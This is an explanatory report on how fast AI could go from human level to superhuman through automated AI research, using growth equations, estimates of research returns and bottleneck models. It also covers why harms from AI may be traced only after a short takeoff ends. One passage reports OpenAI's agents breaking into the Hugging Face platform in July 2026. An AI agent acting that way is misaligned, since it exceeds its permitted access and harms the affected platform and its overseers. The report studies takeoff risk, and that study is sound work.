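# Fast takeoff from human-level to superhuman AI, and the difficulty of tracing social harms to AI while it happens

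## What takeoff from human-level AI means, and why tracing harms is part of the question

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that match skilled people to systems far above human ability. The word also refers to the period this transition takes. A takeoff of thirty years would be slow, and most people would call one of eight months fast. Interest in the subject comes from two claims. The first is that AI progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems can do the work of building AI, so that the whole transition would take months or a few years. The second is that a society in the middle of a short takeoff might have no reliable way to tell which of its troubles came from AI, because unemployment, fraud and disease all have many causes, which tend to take years to sort out.

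### Good's argument

Discussions of takeoff usually start from an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea back to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, and to a version that Good published in 1959.

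Good's reasoning shows that a better designer could build a better machine, but not how much better or how soon. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the chain that Good left implicit, in which each system builds a successor that is better at AI research. Ord calls any such chain recursive self-improvement, even if the gains quickly die out. Whether they do depends on how fast research gets harder as it advances, which Good did not try to estimate.

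Good also started from a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, whereas most current versions of the argument start from AI that merely matches the staff of an AI company. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. By that definition, an intelligence explosion is one possible cause of a short takeoff, and there could in principle be others.

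### Where human level lies

There is no single scale on which AI reaches "human level". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of artificial general intelligence that forecasters and companies use. Some compare the machine with a typical worker, and others with the best professional in every cognitive field. One instead requires an effect on the economy as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116.

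The AI systems of late 2026 make the difficulty worse. They surpass experts at some work and trail them at other work, so there is no good answer to the question of when such a system reached human level in general. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working autonomously, beat human experts on a research problem in AI safety, and another in which AI systems sometimes predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would succeed. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people complete in hours or days.

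Most takeoff models get around this by considering only AI research and defining human level as the point where AI can do all of it. A strict version of this definition requires a system that could replace any remote research or engineering employee at a leading AI company. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers using a looser version, which requires only that the system contribute meaningfully to building frontier models. Today's systems already meet the looser definition but not the strict one. The strict one is what matters for takeoff, because partial help with AI research only weakly speeds up further AI progress.

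When a product is used to improve itself, the feedback loop becomes strong only if the product does a large share of the work. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose Google makes finding things on the internet 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement arrives almost no sooner. Bostrom calls the point at which a system's own actions become the main source of its further improvement the "crossover". Full automation of AI research is a more demanding condition, since people may still be doing a substantial minority of the work at the crossover.

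One drawback of the threshold is that a system could pass it and still be worse than a plumber at plumbing. The upper end of the transition is similarly uneven. Chan and colleagues allow that a "superhuman" system might exceed people in some fields of science and still handle physical objects badly. Writers also disagree about where the upper end is. Bostrom puts it beyond the point where one AI system equals the whole of human civilisation, while Sarma and colleagues require abilities substantially above human performance in virtually all domains. Two people who expect the same pace of progress can therefore give different lengths for the takeoff because they define its end differently.

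### Arrival, duration and smoothness

*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes at length a passage in which Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which is relevant to when human-level AI will arrive but has almost no relevance to how long the transition to superhuman AI would take once it began. It is consistent to expect human-level AI in fifty years and superhuman AI a month later, or to expect human-level AI soon and superhuman AI a generation after that.

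Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* found his case weak. Much of what people now call a fast takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's terms. In the position Sarma and colleagues call "rapid takeoff", for example, years of progress happen in months or weeks, which falls between his moderate and fast classes. Few people still expect a slow takeoff in his sense, at least among those who write about the risks. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on those risks, even the more gradual scenarios under discussion take years, not centuries.

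A rival definition is based on economic growth rather than AI's abilities. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, as Sarma and colleagues relate, that a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be a very rapid boom. If AI improved rapidly inside the companies that build it while the outside economy barely changed, a takeoff would already be under way by Bostrom's definition but would have hardly begun by Christiano's. This report uses Bostrom's definition, which concerns the time AI takes to go from human level to far above it, and treats the spread of AI through the economy as a separate matter.

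People often confuse whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps with how long it takes. Christiano argues that progress will be smooth because AI will accelerate AI research slightly before it does so modestly, and modestly before it does so dramatically. Smooth progress can still be fast enough to take AI from human level to far beyond it within a year. A slow transition can also include a jump, for example if a new training method produced a sudden leap and a decade of small gains followed. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed largely agreed on the path from coding assistant to autonomous AI developer, but disagreed about what happens next. Academics were more doubtful of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies.

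### What tracing a harm involves

The length of a takeoff matters because people usually make a technology safe by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this as a reason to think slow takeoffs are generally safer, since people could observe and experiment with weaker systems before any system could cause a catastrophe. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would by default leave no time for "slow trial and error". Trial and error also requires someone to find out which harms the technology caused.

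Attribution here means establishing how much of an observed harm would not have happened without AI. Suppose an insurer installs an AI system and fifty claims clerks lose their jobs. If forty of them would have lost their jobs anyway because of falling sales, the harm attributable to AI is ten jobs, even though the software took over the work of all fifty. Philosophers and computer scientists call this a counterfactual account of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) states it in general form: a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had nobody taken it. The paper also describes a competing account based on whether the decision was an actual cause of the harm, which might well include all fifty clerks. The counterfactual account is more useful for judging AI's effects on a society because it measures what would change if people used less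 AI. It also makes attribution hard, because researchers can't observe the world without AI and have to estimate it.

Climate science has faced the same problem for decades, because there is no untouched copy of the planet to compare ours with. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, separates two tasks. Detection means showing that something has changed in a defined statistical sense, without explaining why. The test might be, for example, that random variation had less than a 10% chance of producing the change. Attribution means weighing the contributions of several possible causes and stating how confident one is in the result. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) warns that detection "does not imply attribution of the detected change to the assumed cause." For harvests or coastlines, much of the work is separating the effect of climate change from direct human influences and natural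 disturbances, as ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions* explains. Similarly, an economist asking whether AI raised unemployment has to separate its effect from those of interest rates and trade.

A society can notice a harm without being able to identify its cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury is the poison. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that argues for halting the development of more powerful AI, gives a more modern example. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, everybody would notice the pandemic, but the pathogen itself might carry no sign that AI had helped to make it. Scientists have still not settled where COVID-19 came from or where the 1918 influenza began. The essay is concerned with events that would change public opinion, so for its purposes it is enough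 if people believe that AI was responsible. Tracing a harm to AI also requires evidence that the belief is true, because blaming AI for a harm it did not cause is a tracing failure too.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats causation as a necessary condition for legal responsibility, but it is not a sufficient one. A court that finds that a chatbot contributed to a death must still decide whether the developer, the company that deployed it or the user is responsible. Ordinary people also keep these judgments partly distinct. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments that asked participants separately about causality, blame, foreseeability and what would have happened otherwise. When an AI system was split into a language model and a tool that acted on its output, participants judged the tool to be more of a cause. Such experiments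 can't establish what caused a harm, but they show how people assign causes, which may influence juries.

### The joint claim

The attribution delay is the time between the start of a harm and reliable evidence that AI caused it. If this delay is longer than the takeoff, society learns which harms AI caused during the takeoff only after it is over.

Let the takeoff last T months and the delay in tracing a harm to AI be D months. If a harm begins s months after AI reaches human level, the evidence arrives at month s + D, which falls within the takeoff only if s + D is less than T. In an 18-month takeoff with a 24-month delay, no harm that begins during the takeoff can be traced before it ends. Shortening the delay to 12 months makes this possible only for harms that begin in the first six months, so even a delay well below the length of the takeoff leaves harms from most of the period untraced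 until after it ends. A harm that began a year before AI reached human level would be traced at month 12 with the 24-month delay, six months before the takeoff ends. The joint claim is therefore compatible with society knowing something about AI's harms when a takeoff begins, although lessons from weaker systems may transfer poorly to much stronger ones.

Ord reaches a conclusion close to the joint claim, but for a different reason. He argues that recursive self-improvement would allow larger jumps in ability from one model release to the next, and that society would lose its chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. On his account, those harms never happen because the intermediate systems hardly exist, whereas the joint claim is that they do happen but the evidence about them comes too late.

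A fast takeoff and difficulty in tracing harms can each occur without the other. The takeoff might last twenty years, in which case society could live with a five-year delay in tracing harms. COVID-19 shows that a cause can stay in dispute for years without any takeoff. A takeoff could also be very short and some of its harms still easy to trace. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident that Chan and colleagues describe, OpenAI published an account of it the same month. Break-ins are easier to trace than a slow decline in demand for junior accountants because they leave logs.

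The speed of takeoff and the difficulty of tracing harms can also affect each other. Rapid change makes it harder to estimate what the world would be like without AI, so tracing harms would take longer just when there was least time for it. But Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the work of steering and adapting to risks, and tracing harms is part of that work. How much this would help depends on when such AI arrives, and Forethought expects some of the challenges to come before there is any superintelligence that people could trust to help with them.

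## How AI research could speed itself up

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI systems that can do all of its research. The systems look for better algorithms and better training data. When they find a change that lets the same AI run on half the computing power, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and all of them can look for the next improvement. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating through better algorithms and data alone.

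The AI workforce would probably be large early on. Training a frontier AI system takes far more computing than running one copy, so the chips used for training can then run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated the number at probably hundreds of thousands for the frontier systems of early 2025, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. But each copy may not do as much work as a human researcher. If an AI system has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expected this disadvantage to shrink quickly as the systems needed less computing to run.

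A growing workforce doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the work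 needed for each doubling.

### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for this contest, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth. Ord writes it as follows:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances.

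Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β). If β is above zero and the number of human researchers is fixed, this rate falls as A rises. Technology has nevertheless kept growing exponentially, which Jones attributed to exponential growth in the population and, with it, the supply of researchers.

AI researchers differ from human ones in that better technology directly produces more of them. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work an AI system does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and let C be the computing that the company devotes to research. The amount of research labour is then L = C × A, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

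dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down, and if the two are equal, it stays exponential. The stock of computing affects how fast progress happens but not which case applies.

The same condition can be written as a ratio, r = λ/β, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson call r the returns to software research. It is the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work ever put into the field, doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good. Researchers can therefore try to measure r before AI takes over the research, since human effort has been raising efficiency for years.

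In what follows, r always means λ/β. Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ = β, but they usually differ otherwise. With λ = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the ratio is 4 and Ord's exponent is 1.75.

### What different values of r imply

If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months, about the pace that Eth and Davidson estimated for AI software in early 2025. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

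| r | β | Ord's exponent | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 1.35 | 7 years | 27 years |

At r = 2, the equation predicts infinitely many further doublings in the three weeks after the tenth, which nobody takes literally. Ord compares the equation to exponential growth, which often describes the early part of a process well and then fails as the process runs into limits. The equation could likewise be accurate over a range that matters before it breaks down.

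Whether r is above or below 1 determines the long-run outcome, but early progress doesn't change abruptly at that threshold. Under the same assumptions, the first ten doublings take 46 months at r = 1.1 and 87 months at r = 0.9. The difference is large, but either would be a short time for a thousandfold gain.

The length of the first doubling also matters, because the later doubling times scale with it. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation of AI research could cut it to a month or two. If it took one month, ten doublings would take a little over three months at r = 2 and about four and a half years at r = 0.7. Even in the slower case, AI software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson call such a case a fizzle but point out that the rapid first year would start from AI that was already extremely capable.

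Duplicated effort moves both cases closer to steady exponential growth. If λ is 0.5, β changes so that r stays the same, and the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 31 months instead of 20 at r = 2, and just under 11 years instead of 27 at r = 0.7. AI researchers might duplicate less work than human researchers do, since copies of one system could share their memories and databases.

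### Solomonoff's model

Computer scientists modelled this loop decades before economists did. In the usual summary of their reasoning, computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once AI systems running on those computers do the research, each doubling of speed also doubles the pace of research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months, so the infinite series of doublings ends after four years.

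In the original model, from *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing was halving every four years and that its rate of decline would rise in proportion to the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. Yearly spending on AI computers, which kept getting cheaper, added machines to that community. If a year's spending at the initial price buys machines equal to the entire human community, the equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending they take 11 years, and with a hundredth they take 21.5 years, so a hundredfold cut in the budget makes the wait less than five times as long.

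Solomonoff thought the middle case, at ten million dollars a year, was plausible. He added that such infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

In Jones's terms, Solomonoff set β to zero, meaning that the work required for each doubling never increases. Each doubling can take half as long as the one before only under this condition, which leaves r with no finite value. In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff also argued that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could communicate far better than human colleagues. That would put λ above 1 and accelerate progress further, but Ord's version of the equation rules this out.

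The history of computer chips contradicts the assumption that β is zero. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, as an example of ideas getting harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the doubling only by spending far more on research.

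But the same figures imply a high r. Forty-three years at that pace is about 21 doublings of the technology, and an eighteenfold increase in yearly research effort is about four doublings of the input. Dividing the first by the second puts r at around 5. Davidson's estimates for computing hardware, which Eth and Davidson cite, are about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. These estimates may be too high, because chips also got cheaper through practice and mass production. Still, a field with steeply diminishing returns can have an r far above 1.

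### Estimates of r for AI software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the time research effort takes to double by the time efficiency takes to double. Eth and Davidson rely most on the research group Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition. The computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th percentile of 2.4.

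Epoch's central estimates of r for neighbouring fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate an r of 4 for algorithms in general, because the median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Progress varied widely between families, and nearly half hardly improved over several decades.

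Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r. Developers also improve AI systems after the main training, for example by fine-tuning them or connecting them to tools, and these gains multiply with those from better training. They think this might double r, and that new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, might double it again. Their best guess is an r of roughly 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when researchers had growing computing power for experiments. Adjusting for a fixed stock of chips lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2.

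This range leaves the pace of progress very uncertain. If λ = 1 and the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 20 months at the top of the range and more than 500 years at the bottom.

The evidence behind the range is also weak. A count of authors is a poor measure of research effort, and errors in it directly affect r. If the number of authors doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every nine, r is 1.3. If the real effort doubled every eight months, because newer researchers had better tools, the same efficiency data would give 0.9. The image-recognition figure also measures the compute needed to train a system, whereas the loop depends on the compute needed to run one. The two fell at similar rates in one OpenAI study of image recognition, which is somewhat reassuring. For language models, the kind of AI most likely to automate research, Eth and Davidson could cite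 only a preliminary analysis by Epoch, which suggested that r was at least as high. The two possible doublings are based on judgment.

The estimates suggest that several technical fields have had an r above 1 for long periods. But they give no strong reason to think that r will be above 1 for AI software after researchers' supply of chips stops growing.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put Good's reasoning into a form that makes its assumptions easier to see. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ if it exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument has three premises:

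1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war or a decision not to build them. His timescales are also loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Even if the argument succeeds, the takeoff could therefore be far too slow to count as fast.

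Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Thorstad accepts this premise for the sake of argument.

The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Some ways of creating a human-level mind are hard to improve on, such as ordinary reproduction, where getting better at the process doesn't give parents cleverer children. Machine learning is easier to improve because developers can refine the learning algorithm or extend the training. The premise would fail if human intelligence were at or near the limit of what is possible, but Chalmers sees little reason to believe that. AI systems already beat experts at some research tasks, which makes a general ceiling at human level harder to defend.

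Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. Chalmers supports it with a chain in which each system is significantly more intelligent than its creator and can therefore create something significantly more intelligent than itself. The chain depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach superintelligence. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

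If the proportionality thesis fails early, the chain produces very little. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and a 2.5% gain in the one after. If the gains keep halving, the total gain approaches only about 21%. In Jones's equation, the thesis amounts to an r of at least 1, if every generation takes the same time to build.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but spends only a few sentences on it. His main evidence against it is that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important, even though, he suggests, the difference in their design ability was relatively small. He also argues that if gains in intelligence did run out, a modest gain combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects.

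### Whether the growth would last

Thorstad mainly objects that Chalmers and others assume sustained growth in intelligence without showing that it would happen. Many quantities grow explosively for a while and then level off. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that extrapolating a well-known 1960 model gives an infinite population in 2026. Growth has since slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

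Chalmers's Turing example is weak support for a claim about dozens of successive generations. Thorstad points out that it covers a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also depends on treating intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and the machines he designed may have had no design ability at all.

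Thorstad's reasons for doubt include bottlenecks and physical limits, but the one most relevant to r is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI doesn't remove this problem, because it comes from the subject rather than the researchers. Even a mild decline in research productivity would become severe if it compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

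Jones's equation already includes this effect, as β. Progress need not slow just because every doubling is harder than the last, since the workforce might double while the difficulty rises by only half. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns. But he argues that accelerating growth through many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so those who make it bear the burden of proof.

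Sustained acceleration is rare in the history of technology, but it is one of two ordinary outcomes in Jones's equation, because steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1. Someone who accepts the equation, and accepts that AI will do the research, therefore has no obvious reason to begin with a strong presumption against acceleration. Their conclusion then has to depend mostly on the evidence about r.

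Thorstad's objection to local evidence applies to that evidence too. An r of 1.4 for image recognition between 2012 and 2022 is weak evidence of what r will be after AI software has improved another thousandfold, and r must fall to zero at whatever limit physics sets. Ord argues mathematically that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. An r above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion, and Ord suggests also tracking how r changes over time.

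Eth and Davidson think the limit is probably far away. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, whereas training the largest AI systems of early 2025 took close to 10^26. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be about a hundredfold improvement, or nearly seven doublings, and they expect the gap to be larger by the time AI can automate research. The comparison leaves out the long evolution that gave the brain its initial structure, so some of this improvement may not be possible. It also doesn't show how hard the improvements would be to find.

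How long r has to stay above 1 also depends on what one is trying to show. Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, defends the weaker idea of a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. One can accept most of Thorstad's argument and still expect such a period.

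Thorstad also objects that growth in computing power may not bring proportional growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If this pattern continues, even exponential growth in intelligence would require its inputs to grow faster than exponentially.

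The strength of this objection depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess ratings, as Ord explains, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent. A player who gains the same number of rating points every year multiplies those odds by the same factor every year, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Intelligence has no agreed scale that would settle which description is right. Jones's equation avoids the problem by measuring research labour instead, but on that measure an explosion could consist entirely of a growing number of AI researchers with the same abilities as the first.

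## What could slow the loop or stop it

The growth equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak researcher can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this assumption implausible for AI research. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a system can't do a task at all, running more copies of it doesn't help, and the loop has to wait for people to do it. The loop may also have to wait for computing power to run experiments, or for the next AI system to finish training.

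### Tasks AI cannot yet do

Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks that take a week each, and AI learns to do nine of them instantly. The project now takes one week instead of ten, and it will keep taking a week however good the AI becomes at those nine tasks. Economists call the remaining task a weak link. Most takeoff models use a growth equation by the economist Charles Jones. In a 2026 working paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, he and Christopher Tonetti argue that weak links would slow an explosion in economic growth.

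Tadepalli applies nearly the same model to AI research. He divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can improve its efficiency on the tasks it can already do, as in the growth equation, or its capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed:

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the human research staff and α (alpha) is the share of tasks AI can do. The exponent contains σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, as in the ten-week project. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, from one of Epoch AI's models of automation.

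The table shows what the model implies. Each figure is a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 1,000 times human labour (σ = 0.61) | Unlimited AI labour (σ = 0.61) | Unlimited AI labour (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 207 | 367 | 10 |
| 99% | 959 | 134,000 | 100 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a thousand AI workers for every human raise output about sixfold, and adding more has almost no effect. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, the same workforce raises output almost a thousandfold, and the last 1% barely limits it. The tasks AI can't do limit output much more if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is close to 0, but even then research at a company whose AI could do 99% of the work might speed up a hundredfold.

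In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. If only efficiency improves, AI gets cheaper at the same tasks, but people still have to do the rest, which limits progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread an AI workforce of fixed size over more and more tasks. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find, just as it would with a fixed number of human researchers.

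Tadepalli expresses the two conditions as ratios, both of which must be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

The efficiency returns are the usual r, but Tadepalli estimates them mainly from the cost of running AI systems and less from the cost of training them. He pools four estimates and concludes that efficiency doubles about every nine months. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have doubled about every 9.7 months since late 2022. This puts efficiency returns at 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

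Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons on METR's tasks have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing. He estimates from the spread of lengths among METR's 96 timed tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

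Both intervals extend well below 1, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Progress accelerated in 49% of them. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not; in 7%, efficiency did but capability did not; and in 7%, neither did. He warns that 49% is not a probability, because it depends on how he chose the ranges. The median simulation gave a capability estimate of 2.01, lower than the headline figure, mainly because the headline figure uses values of σ and of the task-length estimate near the favourable end of their ranges.

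The condition on efficiency returns appears to be the harder one to meet, since these returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. A cut of about 6% would bring the central estimate down to 1. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%.

Estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten or more. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 work supplies Tadepalli's lowest figure, accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the systems' scale. If the other improvements worked largely because companies kept building bigger systems, past progress overstates what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, however, estimate the returns to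 software research for language models at 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21.

Tadepalli's model omits several things that could change the result. It leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and including it would make acceleration less likely. It also assumes that AI never does quite all of the research, so it doesn't cover what would happen after full automation, where most takeoff models start. And if AI became better than the best people at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as greater efficiency at one task, although some forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on that ability.

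The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects humans to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that anyone can specify. People would still do the essential but hard-to-formalise work of connecting those tasks. He cites as a precedent companies where AI writes almost all the code. They still need software engineers, and they ship products only moderately faster than before. This evidence is about present systems, but it also casts doubt on the capability estimate's assumption that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that take longer. Deciding whether to trust a surprising result, for example, may take a researcher ten minutes. If AI is bad at such decisions, a longer horizon won't automate them, and the true capability returns are lower than estimated.

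An AI system can get better at its work without getting better at improving itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods by which AI agents improve, separates the agent from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes and selects changes to it. A fixed improver can produce a series of better agents. To find out whether the loop is getting stronger, researchers would have to test whether later systems find improvements faster than earlier ones, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure.

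### Computing power for experiments

A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between running AI researchers, running their experiments and training the next system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats each of these uses as a separate possible bottleneck, alongside human labour. AI companies often devote much of their computing to experiments. If the number of researchers grows a hundredfold but the number of experiments stays the same, the extra researchers can plan the experiments more carefully and study the results for longer, but they have no additional results to work with.

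How much a shortage of computing would slow the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. This is also written σ, but it is a different quantity from the σ in Tadepalli's model. If it is above 1, labour can replace computing well enough for a growing workforce to keep raising research output without limit. If it is below 1 and labour and computing start out equally important, even unlimited labour can multiply output by at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 2 at σ = 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. At σ = 0, extra labour achieves nothing. A moderate shortage of computing might therefore allow a very large acceleration before stopping it, whereas a severe one would prevent it from starting.

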